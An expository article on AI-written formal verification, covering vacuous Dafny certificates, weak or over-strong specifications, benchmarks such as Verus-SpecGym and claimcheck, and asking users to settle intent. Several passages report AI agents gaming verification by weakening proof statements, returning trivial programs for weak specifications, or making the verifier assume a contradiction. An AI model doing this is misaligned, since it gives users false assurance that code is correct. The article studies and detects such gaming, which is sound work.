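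People have to do more when the property is specific to one system. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging app, in machine code for the Arm processors that phones use. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, and a human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Reading those 26,000 lines closely is a lot of work, but less than reading the proofs, which are about 250 times as long.

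### Assessments by Runtime Verification and Keles

Three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the verification company Runtime Verification critiqued a different project in *The proof is in the spec*. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe Anthropic's agent-building toolkit in Lean, and the work led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find them, but they deny that it shows whether the code is correct. When a language model reads a program and writes a formal version of it, the proof is about that version, which may lack an error path that the original has.

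Their example comes from SysMoBench, a benchmark whose developers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd. Etcd is a database that runs on several machines and keeps them in agreement using a published method called Raft. Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

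This criticism largely doesn't apply to the no-crash proofs, because they are about the compiled file itself and no language model has to restate the program. But all 239 theorems depend on the same model of RISC-V and Linux, so one mistake in it could undermine every one of them. Sharing a model also means that there is only one to check, and that correcting it helps all the theorems. Tolmach and Klaus make a similar point in favour of mechanical translators, where repairing one faulty rule repairs every translation that used it.

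Their second criticism is that a specification may not express what anyone wants, and a valid proof of the wrong property, they write, "is still the wrong result". An agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement, and may end up proving nothing of interest. The no-crash project fixed the statement in advance, so the agent could change only the program. They argue that proving anything stronger requires people to make choices first. Before proving that a queue shared by several threads is correct, someone must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations another thread can interrupt.

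Three weeks after the announcement, Keles called proofs about compiled programs a great example of how to reduce what one has to trust. Such proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct, and they need one model of the machine instead of a separate model for each programming language. Keles thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because the proofs still rely on models of the processor and of Linux, and both need checking. Keles credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating what their proofs assume and leave out.

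The larger worry is who will do that checking. Keles points out that reviewers studied the definitions in seL4 and CompCert for years and other researchers built on the results, yet the systems still had bugs. Few AI-written proofs will receive such attention. Anthropic has at least made outside checking possible in this case by publishing trusted components that had not been public and inviting others to verify the work.

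Keles also doubts that the approach can work for every layer of a system. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose job engineers can define clearly, and a user interface to the seat, which has guidelines and customers' wishes to meet but no formula. Keles thinks one can prove particular facts about such software, but considers it hopeless to talk about verifying it as a whole.

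## An audit of what "verified" meant in AI-written programs

In the no-crash project, people chose one statement in advance, and every proof established that statement. When AI systems write new programs, each task has its own specification, and researchers usually summarize the results as the share of programs a verifier accepted. How much this share means depends on what the specifications required.

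### Acceptance rates for given specifications

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" for tasks in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. In "vibe coding", the model receives only a description in ordinary language. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The best single model for each language solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks, 30.9% of the Verus tasks and 17.9% of the Lean tasks. The figures rise to 82%, 44% and 27% if a task counts as solved when any of nine models solved it.

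Bursuc and colleagues also read a random selection of the accepted solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models sometimes met a weak specification with a trivial program.

In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that easy tasks had inflated these rates. Their benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, with matching specifications in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Dafny initially accepted 55.8%, but a language model compared each program with the task description and rejected more than a quarter of those. Some of the rejected programs made the verifier assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which the specification allowed.

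Success rates rose during 2026. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns the verifier's errors to the model, which gets up to 20 attempts. The system solved 56.4% of 250 competition problems in Dafny, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt.

Models have improved even faster at proving things about programs that already exist. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used Claude Fable 5 to resolve all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. This result is not directly comparable with Gemini 3 Flash's 7.8%, because the system only had to prove or disprove a fixed statement, while Gemini also had to write the program. The same system proved 52.7% of a set of harder statements. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026)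 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 programs in the VeriContest benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 each. When *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in May, the best model proved 13.8% of the programs correct in one attempt, using a different verifier.

Some of these proofs are about idealised programs. In *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of 159 human-written specifications for Rust programs. The tool that translated the programs into Lean replaced floating-point numbers, which computers round, with exact ones. A proof about a translated program can therefore succeed even if rounding errors make the original program's answers wrong.

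Now that many proofs cost about a dollar, it matters more whether the proved statement was worth proving.

### Three questions about a verified program

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single acceptance rate hides three separate questions:

- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what people wanted?

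They illustrate these with a method that should return the maximum of a list. It might look like this in Dafny, where `requires` introduces a precondition, `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and a predicate is a named condition:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
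{
  m := 0;
}
```

`MaxCorrect` is a good specification. It requires m to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger than m. But the method never uses it. Without an `ensures` line, Dafny checks only general properties, such as that the method terminates and never reads past the end of a list. It therefore accepts a method that returns 0 for every list. This is a vacuous certificate, a successful verification that establishes nothing about the task.

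In the next version, the method does refer to the specification, but the specification is too weak:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this version too. For the list 5, 3, 7, the method returns 0, and the postcondition holds because 0 ≥ 0. The predicate is also too strong for any list of negative numbers, because it excludes the right answer. Dafny would reject `m := 0` if the program had both the `ensures` line and the original predicate.

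### A check for references to the specification

Vempaty and colleagues wrote a small program that detects the fault in the first version. Suppose a method has the postconditions E₁, …, Eₙ and comes with a separate specification S. Let Preds(S) be the names of the predicates and functions that S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in Eᵢ. The check accepts the method if and only if

n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i ∃p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

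In words, the method must have at least one postcondition, and at least one of its postconditions must mention something that the specification defines.

The check takes less than 10 milliseconds because it only looks for names in the text. It is therefore itself a syntactic check, and it can be wrong in both directions:

| Postcondition of `Max` | Reference check | Excludes the answer 0 for 5, 3, 7? |
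|---|---|---|
| None | Rejects | No |
| `m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m` | Rejects | Yes |
| `MaxCorrect(nums, m)`, defined as `true` | Accepts | No |
| `MaxCorrect(nums, m)`, defined as `m >= 0` | Accepts | No |
| `MaxCorrect(nums, m)`, with the original definition | Accepts | Yes |

The second and last rows require the same thing of the method. Moving the formula into a named predicate changes the check's result but not what Dafny proves.

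The check was designed for VCG, Vempaty and colleagues' system in which one AI agent writes the specification and another writes the code. If a postcondition mentions nothing from the specification, the agents may have replaced the intended requirement with an easier one. In an audit before VCG's launch, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the check. Vempaty and colleagues caution that confirming this estimate would require the original records, and that a failed check does not prove that a certificate is vacuous.

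When people supply the specification, it can be compared more strictly with the one in the solution. Breen and colleagues' system rejects any solution that drops one of the original preconditions or postconditions, or that uses a command to skip part of the proof. A language model then checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true. But if the AI system also writes the specification, there is no original to compare it with.

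### Programs accepted without a postcondition

In their first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues applied the check to a system from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025). A user asks for a Python function, and a model writes it in Dafny and revises it until the verifier accepts it. A compiler then translates the Dafny code into Python, so the user never sees any Dafny.

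Vempaty and colleagues reproduced this system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every exercise in three Python benchmarks:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the reference check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

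Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs for HumanEval. Only 86 of the 1,625 stated any postcondition, and about 31 referred to a predicate or function in the specification.

The prompt probably explains this. The model was instructed to write a method with the right name and arguments, copy the task description into a comment, and turn the user's examples into `expect` statements. The worked example in the prompt has no `ensures` line, and the model mostly followed that pattern. An `expect` statement is a test that runs with the finished program, and the verifier assumes that it holds without proving it. For most of these programs, Dafny therefore established little more than that they terminate and don't crash, much like the proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries.

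Most of the programs were nevertheless right. On HumanEval, 92.6% passed the basic tests, but the verification had not shown that their answers were correct. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people summarise such results, not the system. Li and colleagues' paper does include a method with a full postcondition, for a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, but their prompt did not ask for one. Their results also showed that acceptance did not guarantee a correct program, since 17 of the 144 programs their system produced for HumanEval failed tests.

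The 1.9% figure makes the problem look slightly worse than it is. Another 3.4% of the accepted programs had postconditions that did not refer to the specification, and some of those may have been good. The more reliable finding is that 94.7% had no postcondition. But it comes from a single model, and another might write more postconditions given the same prompt. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

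On HumanEval, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of those without. The model may have written more postconditions for harder exercises, so this doesn't show that postconditions do any harm. But a team that judged such systems only by their test results would have little reason to ask for postconditions.

### Fully verified programs that failed hidden tests

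The second experiment used VCG, which runs the reference check while it writes programs and discards certificates that fail. Vempaty and colleagues had it write Rust programs in which every component had a Dafny proof that referred to its specification. They then ran tests that VCG had not seen:

| | MBPP-Rust | LeetCode problems in VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
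| Fully verified, but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

If a proved program gives a wrong answer, an error in its specification is an obvious possible cause, but Vempaty and colleagues list several others. The translation from Dafny to Rust or the code that connects the program to the tests could have introduced an error. The tests themselves could be wrong, or the program could have run out of time or memory. The totals don't show how often each of these happened.

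Breen and colleagues' results show that the other causes can matter a lot. They ran the original competition tests on 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, and 89 failed. All 89 exceeded a time or memory limit, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not limit running time, and compiling the programs from Dafny to Python made them slower. But people and language models had reviewed those specifications in advance, whereas VCG writes its own, so bad specifications may account for more of VCG's failures.

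The experiment also has a narrow base. Vempaty and colleagues were testing their own product, and they again used only Claude Opus 4.7.

### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification. If `Max` computes the maximum correctly but its postcondition requires only that m ≥ 0, the method passes every test on lists of positive numbers. But the proof establishes only that the result is at least 0, so a later change could break the method without causing verification to fail.

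Xie and colleagues developed a tool called Post2Exe that tests the postcondition itself. VeriContest consists of 1,006 competition problems, each with a specification, a Rust program and a proof. Post2Exe translates the postcondition into a program that takes an input and a proposed output and reports whether the postcondition accepts the pair. It then runs this program on two sets of examples:

1. Positive examples pair an input with the right output. If the postcondition rejects one, it is too strong.
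2. Negative examples pair an input with a wrong output. If the postcondition accepts one, it is too weak.

For `Max`, a positive example could be the list −5, −3 with the output −3, and a negative example could be the list 5, 3, 7 with the output 0. The postcondition m ≥ 0 wrongly rejects the first and accepts the second.

The right outputs come from the benchmark's verified programs. To get plausible wrong ones, Xie and colleagues asked a language model for five flawed versions of each program and used another tool to make small changes to the code. When they still needed more, they altered right outputs directly. A typical problem has about 270 examples with right outputs and 2,600 with wrong ones.

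When Xie and colleagues applied this to their own benchmark, they found 60 incomplete postconditions, even though experts had been reviewing the specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8, which are not positions, so they added the missing condition. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions. People reviewed the rest, such as postconditions about every integer, which can't be tested by trying each integer in turn.

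Vempaty and colleagues used Post2Exe on the 1,316 VCG programs for VeriContest that had been fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. They also compared each precondition with the benchmark's. Only 535 (40.7%) passed both checks, which suggests that unsuitable specifications are much more common than the 14.82% failure rate implies. But the total doesn't separate bad preconditions from bad postconditions, and a precondition that differs from the benchmark's may be harmless. Vempaty and colleagues want anyone who publishes an acceptance rate to report at least one further check, either of references to the specification or of its meaning.

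Like any test, Post2Exe can miss a requirement that none of its examples covers. It also requires someone to know the correct outputs, which are easy to get for a benchmark with reference solutions but harder to get for a new program.

### Proving that a specification is weak

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) present a tool that can find some weak specifications without knowing the right answers. They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one for every valid input. The tool tries to prove that a specification is either weak or strong.

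To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program and keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts. It then runs them and the original on many valid inputs. If two versions give different outputs for the same input, both outputs satisfy the specification, so the specification doesn't determine the answer.

One real example, very similar to the faulty `Max`, is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. The tool replaced the whole calculation with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a longest allowed step of 1, the original method returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

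To show that a specification is strong, the tool asks Dafny to prove that two calls with the same input must give the same output. Dafny may use only the precondition P and the postcondition Q, not the method's code, so it has to prove

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ∧ Q(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′

The original `MaxCorrect` meets this condition. If y and y′ both satisfy `MaxCorrect`, both are in the list and neither can be larger than the other, so they are equal. The version that requires only m ≥ 0 does not meet the condition, because it allows both 0 and 7.

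Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 methods from two existing benchmarks, and 3,323 of them (85%) had weak specifications. One benchmark, VeriEquivBench, had already labelled its specifications weak or strong, but 70.2% of those labelled strong in its single-method files were weak.

People sometimes want a weak specification. If a map program may return any of several equally short routes, its specification should allow them all. A strong specification can also be wrong. If `Max` were specified to return the smallest number in the list, the specification would allow exactly one answer for every list and so would count as strong. A specification that made `purge` delete every record older than `days` and keep all the others would also count as strong, but it would require deleting the order under legal hold.

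## Translating plain-language requirements into formal specifications

DafnyCert can show that a specification allows exactly one answer, but not that this answer is the intended one. Someone has to check that by comparing the specification with the requirement, which is usually in plain language. Language models now write many specifications from such requirements, and researchers have begun to measure how often the specifications match the requirements.

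### Too weak and too strong

Let R be the set of input-output pairs (x, y) that the requirement allows, and let S be the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful if S = R. It is too weak if S contains a pair outside R, because a verifier could then accept a program that gives a wrong answer. It is too strong if R contains a pair outside S, because a verifier could then reject a correct program. A specification can be both. For example, if m should be the maximum of a list of integers, the specification m ≥ 0 allows wrong values and excludes the correct one when every element is negative.

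Many papers call specifications "sound" or "complete" instead, but they define the terms differently. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification sound if it allows no wrong answers (S ⊆ R). Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls it sound if it rejects no right ones (R ⊆ S). Because the two papers swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete", "too weak" and "too strong" are safer terms.

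The rule that no item may be larger than the next is too weak to specify sorting. An empty list satisfies it, so the specification would allow a program to return [] when given [3, 1, 2]. This mistake is easy to make, and the sorting test printed in *The Specification Spectrum* checks only this rule.

Lahiri describes a similar case in Dafny. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a method that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but an empty list satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include the common elements. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ added that requirement.

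In both examples everyone knew what R was, but a plain-language requirement doesn't always determine R. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that appears more than once. Lahiri specifies the second meaning with a postcondition that requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result.

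| Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | "Keep one copy" | "Drop repeated numbers" | Lahiri's postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Right | Wrong | Rejects |
| [1, 3, 4] | Wrong | Right | Accepts |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | Wrong | Wrong | Accepts |

The postcondition resolves the ambiguity, but it is too weak. It accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, because it counts how often a number occurs in the input but not in the result.

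### Testing specifications on contest problems

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well AI agents translate programming problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. They used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, an agent read the English statement and wrote a precondition and a postcondition. It could run Verus and try its specification on three sample tests, and could spend up to 75 minutes and $2.50.

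Comparing the results with specifications written by experts would have been expensive. Agarwal and colleagues instead extended a Verus feature that compiles a specification into ordinary Rust code, much as Post2Exe does with postconditions. The compiled specification takes a particular input and output and returns true or false, so they could run it on four kinds of test:

| Test | Correct response | Average number per problem |
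|---|---|---|
| A valid input | The precondition accepts it | 80 |
| An invalid input | The precondition rejects it | 21 |
| A valid input with a right output | The postcondition accepts it | 78 |
| A valid input with a wrong output | The postcondition rejects it | 55 |

The contests' official tests contain only valid inputs and right outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", in which one contestant submits an input designed to break another's program. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the input becomes a test of the precondition. If the program gives a wrong answer, the input and that answer become a test of the postcondition. Because contestants wrote these programs, the wrong answers are good examples of plausible mistakes.

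Agarwal and colleagues counted a specification as correct only if it passed every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, while three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept, so nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted all of those cases but also at least one that they should have rejected.

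Codex was also inconsistent. In three attempts at each problem, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems, but all three times for only 34.8%. Newer models may well do better.

The failures fell into three groups. In the first, the specification left out a condition on the input. In one problem, the input is n rectangles, at least n − 1 of which share a point, and the program must find such a point. Codex and Gemini both wrote preconditions that checked the coordinates but not that such a point exists, so they allowed inputs for which no program could give a right answer. A precondition that accepts too much makes the specification harder to meet, because the program has to handle inputs it should never receive.

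Other specifications accepted wrong outputs. One problem requires pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. Codex's specification required only that the numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another problem requires four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/A, where P is the perimeter and A the area. Codex defined a formula for comparing two rectangles but never used it, as with the `MaxCorrect` predicate. Kimi K2.6's specification required only two pairs of equal lengths, so it accepted 12, 12, 1 and 1 when the available sticks had lengths 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000.

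The third group rejected correct outputs. One problem is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie in at least one of several circles. Gemini tried to compute the count in its specification by sorting and merging intervals, but the specification rejected 13, the correct answer for a circle of radius 2 with a smaller circle inside it. Opus succeeded with a simpler definition. A specification as complicated as Gemini's is more or less a second program and can have its own bugs.

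The models could often solve problems they had failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues had Codex write Python programs for 187 of the problems where its specification had failed, and 153 of the programs (82%) were correct. Codex was probably trained on far more Python than Verus, which may explain part of the gap. A specification also has to classify every possible answer, while a program only has to produce one right answer.

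Codex then checked its own specifications. It approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed. The check was still useful, because 36% of all the specifications were wrong but only 14% of the approved ones were. A different model might catch more errors, since Codex may have misread a problem the same way when writing the specification and when checking it.

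### Specifications that copy a program's mistakes

The agents in that test saw only the English statement. When the code already exists, a model can read it too, which helps with details such as loop invariants but can mislead the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), using 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave three models each requirement and program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification that the verifier Frama-C could check.

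A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is wrong. Wang and colleagues classed each model's specifications as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The true share may be higher, particularly for GPT-5.5, because they could not classify a third of its specifications for these programs and counted none of those as faithful. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes.

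Of the 903 faulty programs, the number that passed verification ranged from 33 with GPT-5.5 to 83 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. For all three models, more than half of these passes came from specifications that repeated the program's mistake. The rest came from specifications too weak to catch it.

On the 500 correct programs, Frama-C verified 22.7% of the specifications the models wrote from the code alone and 18.5% of those they wrote from the code and the requirement. One problem asks how many cells a rhombus has after n steps if it grows by a ring of cells at each step. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. Given the requirement as well, the model described how the rhombus grows, which is closer to the requirement's wording, and Frama-C couldn't complete the proof. A team that keeps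 whatever the verifier accepts will therefore tend to keep specifications that repeat the code.

### Translating a specification back into English

Reading the requirement can also mislead a model that is judging a specification. If the requirement is to sort a list, the model may assume that the specification describes sorting and overlook that it requires something weaker. To avoid this, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. The first describes the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement. The second compares this description with the requirement and decides whether they mean the same thing.

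One example is a Dafny method that should remove the first element of an array. Its postcondition is `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`, where `a` is the original array and `c` the result, which requires removing the last element instead. The code also removed the last element, so Dafny accepted it. One model described `c` as containing all elements of `a` except the last, and a second model compared this description with the requirement and reported the mismatch.

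Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text. To get unfaithful pairs, they or earlier researchers altered one side of a correct pair, for example by changing a number or negating a statement. A judge could score well just by detecting edits, so they added 1,029 controls in which an edit changes the wording of the formal text but not its meaning, such as replacing P with "not not P" or "P and true". A judge that rejects every edited text gets all of these controls wrong.

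The score below averages two percentages: the share of faithful pairs the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs it rejects. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50.

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless edits and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
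| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck gains 8.2 to 9.8 points over the first row. Some of that gain comes from the list, which claimcheck's judge also receives. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and claimcheck gains 4.2 to 6.0 points over it. Hiding the requirement from the first model seems to matter. When Amster and colleagues showed that model the requirement, the share of unfaithful pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points.

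Most of claimcheck's gain over the single model with the list comes from rejecting fewer faithful specifications, which saves people time but doesn't prevent them from approving wrong ones. Claimcheck caught 94.5% of the unfaithful specifications in the Dafny pairs, compared with 92.3% for the single model. In the Lean pairs, it caught 88.4%, compared with 95.9%. Someone worried about approving a wrong specification might therefore prefer the single model for Lean, despite its lower overall score.

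The gain also depends on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by up to 27.5 points over its unaided score. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, already scored between 92 and 96 with the list, and the two-step method changed its score by less than a point in every language. In these comparisons the judge saw both the formal text and the description. That version had scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than the one in the table, which might have helped Gemini a little more, though Gemini's scores left little room for improvement.

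Only 362 of the 3,234 pairs concern programs. The others are theorem statements from a mathematics competition, and most of the unfaithful ones in Isabelle and Rocq are negations of the right statement, which are easy to spot. The specifications are also short enough to read at a glance. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study of Lean statements written by models, in which translating the statements back into plain language did worse than comparing the two texts directly.

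*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses a similar comparison to choose among several candidate translations. Its system, Monty, succeeded on 89.7% of the main set of assertions with the better of two open models. It did worse when the English assertion was deliberately wrong, because the models tended to write a valid-looking assertion instead. The same tendency could lead a model to mistranslate a requirement that is unusual but intended. For example, if a company has good reason to keep some records longer than usual, a model might write the more familiar rule instead.

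### Asking the user

All of these checks compare a specification with a plain-language requirement. If the requirement is ambiguous, as "remove duplicates" is, they can't determine which meaning its author intended. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, concludes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of correct answers.

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. These can be individual tests, assertions that run with the program, or logical conditions that a verifier proves. The most complete specifications, written in specialised languages, allow a tool to generate the program from them. Researchers have used one such language to turn English descriptions of 20 network formats into verified parsers. Lahiri doesn't think every project needs to go that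 far. Even a few tests can help if they cover the points where the model is most likely to have misunderstood the user.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that looks for those points. A model writes several candidate programs and a number of tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, scoring each test by

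score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group)

where one group passes the test and the other fails it.

Suppose five programs remove duplicates from a list. Three keep one copy of each number, and two remove every number that appears more than once. The test "[1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4]" scores 2/3 because two programs pass it and three fail. The test "[1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]" scores 0 because all five pass it. TiCoder therefore shows the user the first test for confirmation. If the user confirms it, TiCoder discards the three programs that fail, without the user having to read them.

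Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, mostly from academia. Each person did three small Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Each task came with four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one based on the benchmark's own solution. Without TiCoder, participants judged the code correctly 40% of the time. When they approved or rejected two tests first, this rose to 84%, partly because they had fewer programs left to compare.

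In a third version, participants had to write the expected output themselves, and they were right 64% of the time. With so few people, the improvement over 40% was not statistically significant. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with this answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. When a user gives a wrong answer, TiCoder discards the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues add that if TiCoder had suggested 3, some people might not have noticed the mistake.

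General formulas seem to be harder to judge than examples. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report an experiment in which 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with a postcondition written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as random guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

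In this experiment, an "incorrect" postcondition was one that was too strong, meaning it rejected at least one right answer. The hardest example was finding the common elements of two lists, the same task that had misled Lahiri's expert reviewers. The postcondition wrongly rejected [1] as the answer for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] because it required the 1 to appear twice. Only 10% of participants noticed a problem.

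Many of the postconditions came with an explanation in English. Accurate explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy. Explanations that left out one of the conditions led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and made people more confident than having no explanation. The participants were judging functions that other people had designed, and might have done better with their own. But the result suggests that claimcheck's English descriptions may be more useful to a model than to a person.

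### Three views of the translation problem

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering (*Prediction*, December 2025). He thinks that once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. AI could help with that too, by translating between English and formal language. Kleppmann accepts that some subtleties may get lost, but says this "seems like a manageable risk".

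How manageable the translation problem looks depends on which results one uses. Among the specifications that Codex wrote and then approved, 14% were wrong. If a project needed 20 such specifications and the errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were right would be about 5%. A more optimistic estimate, which combines Gemini's 77.8% success rate with claimcheck's results on the Dafny pairs, is that fewer than 2% of the approved specifications would be wrong. The chance that all 20 were right would then be about 70%. This estimate is probably too generous, because claimcheck was tested on errors that researchers had planted, and a model's own errors may be harder to find. A 70% chance, with some tests added, might be good enough for a web shop but would not be for an aircraft.

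Livshits, in *The Specification Spectrum*, is more sceptical and argues that formal verification has only moved the need for precision from the program to the specification. Livshits thinks a complete specification for a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Codex's results give this some support, since Codex could often write the program but not the specification. However, those results don't cover messy applications, and for contest problems the specification can be much shorter than the program.

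Kleppmann and Livshits disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the specification with different things. Kleppmann finds a specification much easier to write than a proof, and the Signal project supports this, with 250 lines of proof for every line that people have to trust. Livshits compares the specification with the program. A specification could easily be harder to write than the program and still far easier to write than the proof. Now that AI writes the proofs, the comparison with the program matters more, because people still have to get the specification right.

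Moving the burden also has a benefit that Livshits doesn't mention. As Lahiri points out, people can test a specification on examples before any program exists. An hour spent checking that `MaxCorrect` rejects wrong answers would protect every later version of `Max`.

Verus-SpecGym could test thousands of specifications without asking anyone because the organisers of the contests had already decided which answers were right and had written programs to check them. This is consistent with Lahiri's claim that only the user can settle what is right, since the organisers were the users and the tests recorded their decisions.

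The experiments show that users have trouble exercising this authority because, although they know what they want, they often can't tell whether a formula expresses it. Lahiri reports that automated tests found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors. It would be sensible to have machines search for inputs on which two readings of a requirement differ, and to ask people only about those inputs. TiCoder already does this for short functions. Lahiri lists the extension to real systems as an open problem, since much of their behaviour involves stored data, several things happening at once, or changes to code that never had a specification.

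### Why a safety goal is harder to translate

The problems in these studies are unusually well stated. A contest problem gives the range of every input and the exact form of the output, usually with worked examples, because people have to solve it without talking to the author. A requirement like "Do not lose anything a customer may still need" gives no input ranges, output format or examples.

No specification of `purge` can be faithful if it refers only to records and dates. Suppose the store contains one fourteen-month-old order and the company calls `purge(365)`. Deleting the order is right unless it is under legal hold. The records, the dates and the result are the same with or without a hold, so any set S of inputs and outputs must either allow the deletion in both cases, which is too weak when there is a hold, or forbid it in both, which is too strong when there isn't. The engineer's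 repair worked because the new `on_hold` field made the two inputs different.

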